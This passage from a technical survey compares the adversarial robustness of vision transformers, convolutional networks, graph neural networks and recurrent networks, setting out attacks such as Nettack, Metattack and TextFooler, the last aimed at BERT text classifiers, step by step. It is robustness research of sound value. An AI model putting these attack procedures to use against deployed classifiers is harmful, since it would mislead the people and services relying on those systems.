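Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because the networks ranked similarly in a test that doesn't use input gradients. In randomized smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The defender can then prove, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size changes that answer. Shao and colleagues put a denoiser in front of each network and could prove resistance at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 for 39.7% of pictures with ViT-S/16 and 26.8% with ResNet-50.

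However, the networks were not all trained the same way. Shao and colleagues used public weights and argued that each designer had tuned the training to suit the network. In their own tests, though, training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy under AutoAttack by 20 points, to 59.8%. Shao and colleagues also found that pre-training on larger collections of clean images did not improve robustness, while *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reported that it did.

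Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that comparisons of the two architectures often set a large transformer against a small ResNet and trained them differently. They trained DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million) for 100 epochs each on ImageNet, and the two reached nearly equal clean accuracy, at 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, DeiT-S was still ahead, but only by 22.1% to 17.8%. At a limit of 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to zero.

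The same architectures score very differently from one paper to the next, even with the same attack and the same stated budget of 0.001:

| Study | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 43.1% (version trained with a teacher network) | 13.2% (variant) | 7.9% |
| Bai and colleagues | 22.1% | 17.8% | not tested |
| Fu and colleagues | 51.9% | 25.4% | 43.3% |

Training may explain much of the spread for DeiT-S, since Bai and colleagues trained their own version on a shorter schedule. Training is less likely to explain the spread for Swin-S, because both studies that tested it used publicly released weights. They could have run the attack differently, for example by applying the budget before or after rescaling the pixel values. Their Swin-S results differ by 35 points, which is more than the difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in any of the three studies.

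### Matching the training

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on single-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. With its usual ReLU activation, ResNet-50 kept 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers normally use, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.51%.

Bai and colleagues describe this as giving the convolutional network the transformer's training recipe, but the activation function is part of the network's structure. The rest of the recipe didn't work on the ResNet, because DeiT's optimizer made training collapse and its heavy augmentation made training unstable. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe reduced its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%. DeiT-S also collapsed under its own recipe until Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually over the first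 ten passes through the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a structural difference other than attention can account for the gap, but it doesn't compare the networks under identical training.

Training clearly explained the difference in another of their tests, which pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the picture. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%. The standard DeiT recipe includes both, so the DeiTs in the Patch-Fool experiments had training that helps against pasted textures but were still weak against a single optimized patch.

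### Adversarially trained transformers on ImageNet

Better training methods broke the tie at 35.5% by raising the two families' accuracy by different amounts. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) changed the usual transformer recipe by removing the heavy augmentation, multiplying the penalty on large weights by ten, and raising the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

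| Network | Parameters | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 million | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% |

(PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple averaging, kept its original weight penalty because training collapsed with the larger one.)

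Changing the training recipe reverses the networks' ranking. PoolFormer has the highest accuracy under the usual recipe, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has the highest under the light one. XCiT-S12 gained 13.1 points, 9.4 of them from removing the augmentation. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain its score, since the random search in AutoAttack didn't fool the network on any image where the gradient-based attacks had failed.

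Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the better networks also train on stronger attacks. One or two attack steps came closer to the loss reached by 200 steps of PGD on XCiT and ConvNeXt under the light recipe than on a ResNet-50 with GELU, so training with so few steps gave those networks harder examples. For the largest network, XCiT-L12, using two attack steps instead of one during training raised accuracy from 43.78% to 47.60%.

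XCiT's attention layers compare feature channels instead of patches, and it uses convolutions both to divide the image into patches and to mix neighbouring patches. Its success is therefore not clear evidence for attention between patches.

Convolution at the input also matters in other adversarially trained networks. Singh and colleagues compared ViTs and ConvNeXts on ImageNet and replaced the step that cuts the image into patches with a short stack of convolutions. This made the networks more robust to the maximum-norm attacks used in training, and helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Shao and colleagues seemingly found the opposite when they put a ResNet in front of a ViT. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary training lets the early convolutions pick up fragile fine detail, while adversarial training penalizes this. Similarly, batch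 normalization harms undefended networks but not fully adversarially trained ones.

With the new input stage, ConvNeXt was the most robust to maximum-norm attacks across a range of model sizes, and ViT was the most robust to types of attack not used in training. Transformers lead RobustBench's ImageNet list, but this doesn't contradict the controlled comparison because the list ranks models without controlling for how they were trained.

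### Small images and limited data

On CIFAR-10, transformers depend heavily on extra data. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 from scratch and got 39.49% robust accuracy at 8/255. Synthetic images raised this to 47.88%, and adversarial pre-training on ImageNet raised it to 56.14%. The larger XCiT-L12 reached 57.58% after pre-training, compared with 54.92% for an earlier WRN-28-10 pre-trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

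Wu, Song and colleagues argued in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025) that a lack of data was the main obstacle to making ViTs robust on small datasets. They trained ViTs with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. They used patches only 2 pixels wide, so each picture had 256 of them.

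| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified WRN-70-16, previous record | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

When both networks were trained for the same length of time, ViT-B/2 correctly classified 24 more of the 10,000 test images than the modified WideResNet. The two are therefore about equally robust, although the ViT has a third as many parameters and needs little more than half the computation per image. Wu, Song and colleagues also reported test accuracy for several TRADES settings. ViT-B/2 scored 70.98% at the setting that earlier work had found best for WideResNets.

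The 74.97% result is higher than the 73.71% of the best WRN-94-16, but it required much longer training. Judging by the reported training speeds, that run took about 16 times as much computation as the 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2. RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 table does not include these models.

Training data affected robustness far more than architecture did. ViT-B/2 kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained without synthetic images, and 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. The optimizer also mattered for ViT-B/2, which reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the one usually used for WideResNets, whereas a WRN-28-10 did about equally well with either optimizer.

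Convolutional networks seem to keep an advantage when training images are scarce. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted each of 40 pre-trained networks to six small datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of updating the weights, for 1,440 combinations. Training used maximum-norm attacks at 4/255, and the tests covered clean images, attacks in three norms, and common corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best. Networks that mix convolution with attention also looked promising. Adversarial pre-training was the best choice when little computation was available for adaptation.

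These rankings cover all the tests, so they don't measure resistance to attacks alone. The networks also had at most 90 million parameters, and the largest size group included only one convolutional design, ConvNeXt, alongside three attention-based designs. The advantage for convolution at that size could therefore be specific to ConvNeXt.

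## Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes the connections between nodes as part of its input, so an attacker can change them as well as the features. In an image classifier, the architecture fixes which pixels can influence which units. Researchers usually test attacks on the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), and they usually also use it as the surrogate for designing attacks on other networks. A network that withstands these attacks better than the GCN may be more robust, or it may only appear so because attacks designed on the GCN work less well on networks that differ from it.

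### Message passing

Kipf and Welling designed the GCN, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), for graphs in which only some of the nodes have labels. In citation graphs such as Cora, each paper's features record which words it contains. Let A be the adjacency matrix, whose entry for a pair of nodes is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. One layer computes

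H′ = σ(Â H W), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

H has one row of features per node, W contains the trained weights, and σ is usually ReLU. The identity matrix I gives each node a self-loop, an edge to itself, and the diagonal matrix D contains each node's number of edges, including the self-loop. Multiplying by Â is the message-passing step, which replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. With X as the original features, the two-layer network is

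Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂),

so each prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

The edges contribute a lot to accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8%, while a two-layer dense network that used only the features reached 55.9%. The GCN benefits from homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class.

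An attacker can exploit this reliance on edges by adding or removing them. An edge is either present or absent, so the perturbation budget limits the number of changes rather than their size. Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation graph, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. An attacker could flip any of its 3.9 million node pairs, and about 99.8% of these flips would add an edge.

The attacker doesn't have to modify the target node, because changing a neighbour's edges or features also changes the information the target receives. Training and test data are also less clearly separated than for images, because researchers usually train a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the whole graph, including the test nodes but not their labels. Changing the graph before training is therefore a poisoning attack, and changing it afterwards is an evasion attack.

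### Node degree

Adding an edge usually affects a node less when the node already has many neighbours. In a simplified example, each node has a single feature, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a layer averages the features of the node and its neighbours. A +1 node with two neighbours of its own class has an average of 1. If an attacker links it to a node of the other class, the new neighbour has a weight of 1/4, and the average falls to 0.5. If the node instead has 50 neighbours of its own class, the new neighbour has a weight of only 1/52, and the average falls to 0.96. The attacker needs four such edges to make the average negative for the first node and 52 for the second.

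In a GCN, a neighbour's weight also depends on how many edges that neighbour has. The weight is 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ and dᵥ are the two nodes' numbers of edges, including self-loops. If the target had two neighbours, a new neighbour that previously had one edge gets a weight of 0.29, and one that previously had 50 gets 0.07. Linking a target to poorly connected nodes is therefore more useful to an attacker.

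Published results on degree look contradictory until one compares the budgets. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, allowed two more changes than the target had neighbours. Their attack, Nettack, succeeded at every degree:

| Neighbours of the target | Correct before the attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
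| 6 to 10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21 to 100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| More than 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most five changes, whatever the node's degree. Attacks then fooled undefended networks on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, but on a much larger share of poorly connected ones. Both results fit the averaging example. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that the budget needed to fool the network on a single node usually grows in proportion to the node's degree. Which budget is more realistic depends on whether fifty fake links are much harder for a real attacker to create than two.

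### Nettack

Nettack attacks one node at a time. Retraining a GCN after every possible change would take far too long, so Zügner and colleagues choose the changes on a simpler surrogate:

1. Remove the ReLU from the two-layer GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the surrogate is softmax(Â²XW). Train it on the clean graph.
2. For every allowed change to an edge or feature, compute the surrogate's new scores for the target. The value of the change is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. A positive value means that the surrogate now misclassifies the target.
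3. Make the change with the highest value, then repeat the search on the altered graph until the budget runs out.
4. Train the victim on the altered graph and check its answer for the target.

The second step is fast because changing an edge affects only a few entries of Â², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. The result is exact for the surrogate. A gradient is less reliable here because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while adding an edge changes its value in the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1. In their comparison, the gradient and the actual change in loss sometimes had opposite signs.

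Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so Nettack uses two statistical limits to make its changes hard to detect. The first concerns node degrees, which in many real graphs roughly follow a power law. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees of the original and altered graphs together and another to each separately, and rejects the change if the separate fits are noticeably better. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. The second limit allows a new word in a paper only if it often occurs with words already in the paper. This limit led the attack to add "probabilistic" and "bayesian" to papers on neural networks instead of words such as "david".

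For each of five random splits of the data, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 random ones. Besides the GCN, they tested a column network, which also passes messages, and DeepWalk, which uses random walks to place nodes in a vector space and ignores their features. The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly after retraining, for Cora-ML and a graph of political blogs.

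| Attack | Cora-ML: GCN | Cora-ML: column network | Cora-ML: DeepWalk | Blogs: GCN | Blogs: column network | Blogs: DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 84% | 82% | 93% | 92% | 63% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 52% | 46% | 36% | 56% | 30% |
| FGSM, adapted to graphs | 3% | 18% | 10% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Nettack | 1% | 17% | 2% | 6% | 47% | 6% |
| Nettack through neighbours only | 67% | 68% | 59% | 86% | 62% | 91% |

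Nettack transferred to all three victim models, but not equally well. On the blog dataset, the column network classified 47% of the targets correctly after the attack and the GCN only 6%. Nettack's surrogate is a simplified GCN, so some of the column network's advantage may come from its different structure rather than from general robustness. Even random edges did a lot of damage, partly because the budget lets the attacker more than double a node's number of neighbours.

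### Metattack and attacks that add nodes

Metattack aims to lower accuracy on the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and ask how changing it would affect the loss after training. They train the linearized surrogate for 100 steps and then backpropagate through all of them. The result, called the meta-gradient, includes the effect of each edge on the final weights as well as its direct effect on the predictions. If m is the meta-gradient for a pair of nodes and a is 1 when an edge joins them and 0 otherwise, the pair's score is

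m · (1 − 2a).

The second factor reverses the sign for existing edges, which the attacker can only remove. Metattack flips the highest-scoring pair that satisfies Nettack's limit on degrees, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

With changes amounting to 5% of the edges, the share of misclassified nodes rose as follows:

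| Victim | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.6% to 24.5% | 28.5% to 34.6% | 6.4% to 22.5% |
| Column network | 17.3% to 20.3% | 28.3% to 32.2% | 7.6% to 17.9% |
| DeepWalk | 20.3% to 28.1% | 34.8% to 34.6% | 5.3% to 59.0% |

DeepWalk lost the most accuracy on the blog graph and none on Citeseer, so how the models rank in vulnerability depends on the graph. On Citeseer, the attack made both message-passing networks less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the features.

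Metattack, a poisoning attack, lowers accuracy mainly through the weights that the victim learns. Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The GCN trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the corrupted one, while the other had only 52% even on the clean graph. An architecture can therefore be robust to changes made after training (evasion) but not to the same changes made before it (poisoning).

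Both attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite edges between existing nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) questions this assumption. A spammer on a social network usually can't delete other people's friendships, but can more easily create new accounts. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA, a poisoning attack that adds isolated fake nodes to the graph and uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels one at a time. The final graph is statistically similar to the original but lowers the victim model's overall accuracy. The GCN's weights help this kind of attack because a new node with a single edge counts for more in its neighbour's sum than a well-connected node would.

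### Why attacks link unlike nodes

Of the changes that Metattack made to Cora-ML, 71.4% added an edge between nodes of different classes, and another 15.3% removed an edge between nodes of the same class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that only these two kinds of change increase the loss on a target node if most neighbours share a class. The proof is for a simplified setting with a linear two-layer network, features that indicate the class with some noise, and equal numbers of edges around the target. Changing the target's own edges also has more effect than changing edges further away.

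When Nettack was limited to one change per target on real citation graphs, every successful change followed this rule. On Cora, 99.3% of the changes added an edge. The graph's sparsity partly explains this, because an attacker can link a target to any of thousands of nodes but can remove only the few edges the target already has.

However, linking nodes of different classes isn't enough for a strong attack. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a baseline that randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The baseline used every true label, including those of the test nodes, but only raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Zügner and Günnemann could not identify what made Metattack's edges so much more harmful.

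In heterophilous graphs, connected nodes usually belong to different classes. Zhu and colleagues proved that the best change for an attacker to make in such a graph depends on the nodes' degree, or number of neighbours. Linking a target to a node of another class still works if either has few neighbours. If both have many, linking two nodes of the same class can do more damage, because a well-connected node mostly passes on the features of its neighbours, which usually belong to other classes.

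The reversal requires quite extreme conditions. With five classes and a target that has ten neighbours, the other node must have at least seven under the paper's formula. Even if that node has 20, the reversal occurs only when fewer than about 8% of edges join nodes of the same class. In the more heterophilous of the two test graphs, a patent network, 13.4% did. Nettack nearly always used nodes with one or two neighbours in these graphs, and it always linked nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes. Only 65% of the pairs in the patent network had different true labels, so the attack also exploited the GCN's mistakes.

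Heterophily also changes the ranking of attacks. Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks and found that Nettack had the best average rank on three citation graphs but the second worst on Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilous graphs. With one changed edge, Nettack fooled a GCN on 29.6% of targets in Cora and 1.9% in Squirrel. PR-BCD, which uses gradients to search random blocks of possible edges, succeeded on 32.1% in Cora and 69.9% in Squirrel.

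The averaging example also does not fully explain the result for Squirrel, where nodes have dozens of neighbours on average and a single edge should have little effect. GCNs often classify nodes in heterophilous graphs poorly, so many of their correct predictions probably have margins small enough for a slight change to reverse them.

### Comparing victims

Zhu and colleagues tested a wide range of networks on the same poisoned graphs. The graph attention network (GAT) replaces the GCN's fixed weights with attention weights computed from the features. GraphSAGE keeps each node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. H2GCN does this too, and it passes the outputs of all its layers to the classifier. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ngo and colleagues tested JKNet, an earlier design that also combines the outputs of all layers. The H2GCN results give some indirect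 evidence about the effect of combining layers, but they also reflect the effect of keeping the features separate.

For targeted attacks, Nettack could make up to as many changes as the target node had edges. For attacks on the whole graph, Metattack could change up to 20% of the edges. The table gives accuracy on Cora.

| Victim | Targets, clean | Targets, Nettack | Test nodes, clean | Test nodes, Metattack |
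|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 83.1% | 32.0% |
| GAT | 84.4% | 13.9% | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 82.2% | 54.7% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% | 83.9% | 57.8% |
| GCN with robust aggregation | 77.8% | 40.0% | 77.3% | 29.7% |
| GraphSAGE with robust aggregation | 78.3% | 56.7% | 79.4% | 67.0% |

GAT did worse than the GCN under Nettack and better under Metattack. The difference under Nettack is only eight of 180 targets, so it could be chance. Attention could in principle give an adversarial neighbour little weight, but ordinary training on a homophilous graph does little to encourage this.

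Keeping a node's own features separate helped against both attacks. Suppose the layer in the averaging example gives half the weight to the node itself and half to the average of its neighbours. One hostile edge then lowers the result for the node with two neighbours from 1 to 0.67 instead of 0.5. Hostile edges can control at most half of the result, however many the attacker adds. Zhu and colleagues proved that a larger weight on a node's own features reduces the damage in their simplified setting. The extreme case is a dense network that ignores the edges altogether. It was unaffected by changes to the graph, and under Nettack it beat every graph network tested on Citeseer and the patent network.

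Robust aggregation replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. The version in the table combines a "soft medoid", which gives most weight to the neighbours nearest the centre of the group, with a step that spreads edges over longer distances. If a node and two neighbours have the value +1 and one adversarial neighbour has −1, the average is 0.5 but the median is still 1. Once adversarial neighbours form a majority, both the average and the median change sign, so nodes with few edges remain easy targets. On Cora, robust aggregation more than doubled the GCN's accuracy under Nettack but didn't help it under Metattack.

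### The GCN as surrogate

Nettack and Metattack both choose their changes on a linearized GCN, so none of these models was tested against an attack designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that transferring changes from a GCN is so common in graph research that papers often don't mention it. An architecture can therefore have higher robust accuracy simply because it differs from the surrogate GCN.

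Ngo and colleagues found direct signs of this. On Cora and Citeseer, their version of PR-BCD with a GCN surrogate beat Nettack in all ten comparisons when the victim was also a GCN. Against GraphSAGE and two other designs, it no longer beat even a simple one-step gradient attack. On a larger citation graph with 169,343 papers, the more robust victim depended on the attack. With five changed edges at test time, the shares of misclassified targets were:

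| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD, with a GCN surrogate | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target | 58.7% | 71.3% |

GraphSAGE appears less safe than the other victim under SGA, which was the stronger attack against both, but safer under PR-BCD. On the smaller citation graphs, GraphSAGE had the lowest average error of four undefended designs under Nettack, but only by a small margin, at 44.8% against 48.5% for the next best.

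The choice of target nodes and the victim model's settings also affected the measured success of attacks. Nettack's usual way of choosing targets includes few well-connected nodes, which makes attacks look stronger. Choosing the model's settings by accuracy on held-out data, as a practitioner would, instead of using fixed defaults changed SGA's success against one design by an average of 15 percentage points.

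### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, so it needs another way to represent the edges. Graphormer, for example, adds a learned vector to each node based on its degree and adjusts the attention between two nodes based on the length of the shortest path between them. An attacker who adds one edge can therefore change the attention between many pairs of nodes by shortening the paths between them, whereas in a two-layer GCN the new edge affects only predictions for nodes within two steps of it.

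Degrees and path lengths are whole numbers, so an ordinary gradient attack can't measure the effect of a fraction of an edge, which is a form of gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with smooth versions of five transformers that give the same outputs as the originals on real graphs. If a node's degree is 2.3 during the search, their Graphormer attack mixes 70% of the vector for degree 2 with 30% of the vector for degree 3. An edge with probability p counts as a path of length 1/p, so an unlikely edge barely shortens any path.

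Under these attacks, the transformers were very fragile in many cases and sometimes less robust than message-passing networks. On two datasets for classifying whole graphs, injecting nodes while changing only 2% of the edges could halve accuracy. Foth and colleagues then used the same attacks for adversarial training, which made the transformers substantially more robust, and in some cases much more robust than message-passing networks. As with image transformers, which architecture was more robust depended on how the networks were trained.

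### Re-testing the defences

Attacks on graphs tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes, and many defences try to detect these edges. Jaccard-GCN removes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, but this can also damage a clean graph. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) reports that, on a large citation graph, a learned alternative removed 77% of the adversarial edges but also 30% of the existing ones, and that the Jaccard filter removed considerably more edges.

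An attacker who knows how a defence filters edges can choose edges that pass the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach, selected seven before running any experiments, and designed attacks against each. They first tuned the defences for maximum robustness without loss of clean accuracy. The new attacks lowered measured robustness by an average of 40% across all attack budgets, compared with reusing changes designed against a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

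SVD-GCN failed most severely. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most of the edges Nettack adds. Gradients through this step are unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the clean graph's approximation fixed and weighted each possible change by how well it matched the patterns that the defence keeps. The resulting attack favoured new edges to well-connected nodes and reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. They needed about three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

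Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours, and against a network that aggregates with a soft median. A defence that looks for suspicious added edges has none to filter out when the attacker deletes edges instead. The soft-median network and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some of their advantage over the GCN, but less than their original papers reported.

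The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) was designed to make such comparisons consistent, with fixed rules for attackers and defenders, graphs of several sizes and public leaderboards. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it covers only transfer attacks, so a high rank doesn't show that a defence would survive an attack designed for it. Ngo and colleagues say that it also leaves out poisoning, attacks on chosen nodes, and the distinction between homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

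The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes more than 453,000 experiments, and the defence GNNGuard did very well in it. When attackers changed one edge at test time, they succeeded on an average of only 5% of targets in the citation graphs. But Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks tailored to each defence, arguing that real attackers rarely know which one they face. The 5% figure therefore applies to attackers who don't know the defence, while Mujkanovic and colleagues estimate what attackers who do know it could achieve. On the Chameleon graph, the measured success rate of attacks on GNNGuard was zero because it had deleted every edge. It was no longer using the graph, so no change to the graph could affect its answers.

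Even a tailored attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) addresses this with Roblight, a tool that determines whether any change to the graph within the budget would alter the network's output. Earlier tools passed the whole problem to a powerful general-purpose solver. Roblight improves on them by repeatedly calling fast partial solvers, which can't settle every case on their own. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), researchers know less about defending the features because most defences address only changes to the edges.

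## Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state at each step, so its output can depend on every word, sound or measurement it has read. In a two-layer GCN, by contrast, a node more than two edges away can't affect a prediction. How the recurrent network's hidden state changes along the way determines how much an early input affects the final output and which positions are useful to an attacker.

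### Gradients through time

The simplest recurrent layer computes

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state and σ is usually the S-shaped function tanh. The weights W, U and b are the same at every step. Because the layer feeds its output back into itself, an attacker can't apply the chain rule to it directly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unfolding the loop, which means substituting the formula for each earlier state until only inputs remain. For three steps this gives

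h₃ = σ(W σ(W σ(W h₀ + U x₁ + b) + U x₂ + b) + U x₃ + b).

A recurrent network unrolled over its input sequence is a deep network with one layer per step, in which all layers share weights and each receives a new piece of the input.

Let Dₜ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at step t. The Jacobian of one step is then Jₜ = DₜW. If the classifier uses only the final state h_T, the gradient for the input at step k is

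∂L/∂xₖ = (DₖU)ᵀ Jₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ₊₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Tᵀ · ∂L/∂h_T.

The product contains one Jacobian for each step between the input and the end of the sequence. If each Jacobian shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its length, about 0.5% of the length is left after 50 steps. A factor of 0.99 leaves 61%, and a factor of 1.1 makes the gradient grow 117-fold.

If each input has 0.9 times as much effect on the loss as the input after it, the last ten inputs of a 50-step sequence account for about 65% of the rise in loss that FGSM can cause. Making the sequence longer barely helps the attacker, because all the inputs together never have more than ten times the effect of the last one.

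An early input can still affect the output when its gradient has vanished. If small weights in W shrank the gradient, the input does have little influence. If saturated units shrank it, a larger change to the input could move those units back into their steep range, which the gradient would not show. The second case is a form of gradient masking.

### What LSTM gates change

An LSTM adds a second memory, the cell state c, and controls it with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state:

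cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ).

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the new content g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, the derivative is fₜ. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 61% of the gradient over 50 steps, so an attacker can effectively exploit early positions in a network that has learned to retain them.

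Because the gates depend on the network's input, an attacker can also change a single late word to erase what a cell has stored from all the earlier ones. Suppose a cell holds the value 2 and its forget gate is 0.99, so that 1.98 survives the next step. The gate is a sigmoid, and 0.99 corresponds to a sigmoid input of about 4.6. If the changed word lowers the sigmoid input to −4.6, the gate falls to 0.01 and only 0.02 survives.

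How exposed early inputs are to attack also depends on how the classifier uses the hidden states. If it averages them over all steps, every word has a short path to the output. In a bidirectional LSTM, the backward pass reads the first word last, so that word also has a short path. Most standard text and speech targets use one of these designs, so their early inputs are more exposed than the formula for a single forward pass suggests.

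The task also affects which parts of the input an attack changes. Papernot and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network to turn one ten-step sequence of numbers into another, on data where certain outputs depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change the outputs at steps 5 and 8, their attack made large changes only at input steps 4 and 6. They showed this for a single example and did not measure a success rate.

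### Attacks on words

Papernot and colleagues mainly attacked an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each of 10,000 dictionary words by an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, and averages the LSTM's outputs over all words in the review. For a given word, the attack computes whether each of the 128 numbers should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding, compared with the original, best matches this pattern of rises and falls, and repeats the process with other words until the label changes. The attack made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06.

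These were the network's training reviews, and it had classified all of them correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%. The attack would probably have worked on new reviews too, since networks tend to have larger margins on their training data. The attack also ignored grammar and meaning, which is a more serious limitation. In one case, it made the network label a negative review positive by replacing the first word, "I", with "Excellent".

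An attacker can change every pixel of an image exactly as the gradient indicates, but in text only 10,000 points in the embedding space correspond to words. If the embeddings were random, the best match among 10,000 words would have the desired sign in about 85 of the 128 positions, compared with 64 for a word chosen at random. Replacing a word is also a large change, so the gradient can predict its effect wrongly, as it can when an attacker adds an edge to a graph. The attacker can use the gradient to find good candidates, but has to run the network on each one to find out its effect.

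### Text classifiers under the same attack

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, avoided gradients altogether. Their attack, TextFooler, needs only the victim's predictions and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the score of the correct class drops. This ranks the words by importance.
2. Starting with the most important word, collect up to 50 close synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the meaning of the sentence nearly unchanged, as measured by a separate language model.
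3. If any synonym changes the prediction, use the one that preserves the meaning best. Otherwise use the one that lowers the correct class's score most, and go on to the next word.

The attack targeted 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The first three columns give accuracy before and after the attack, and the last three give the share of words it changed.

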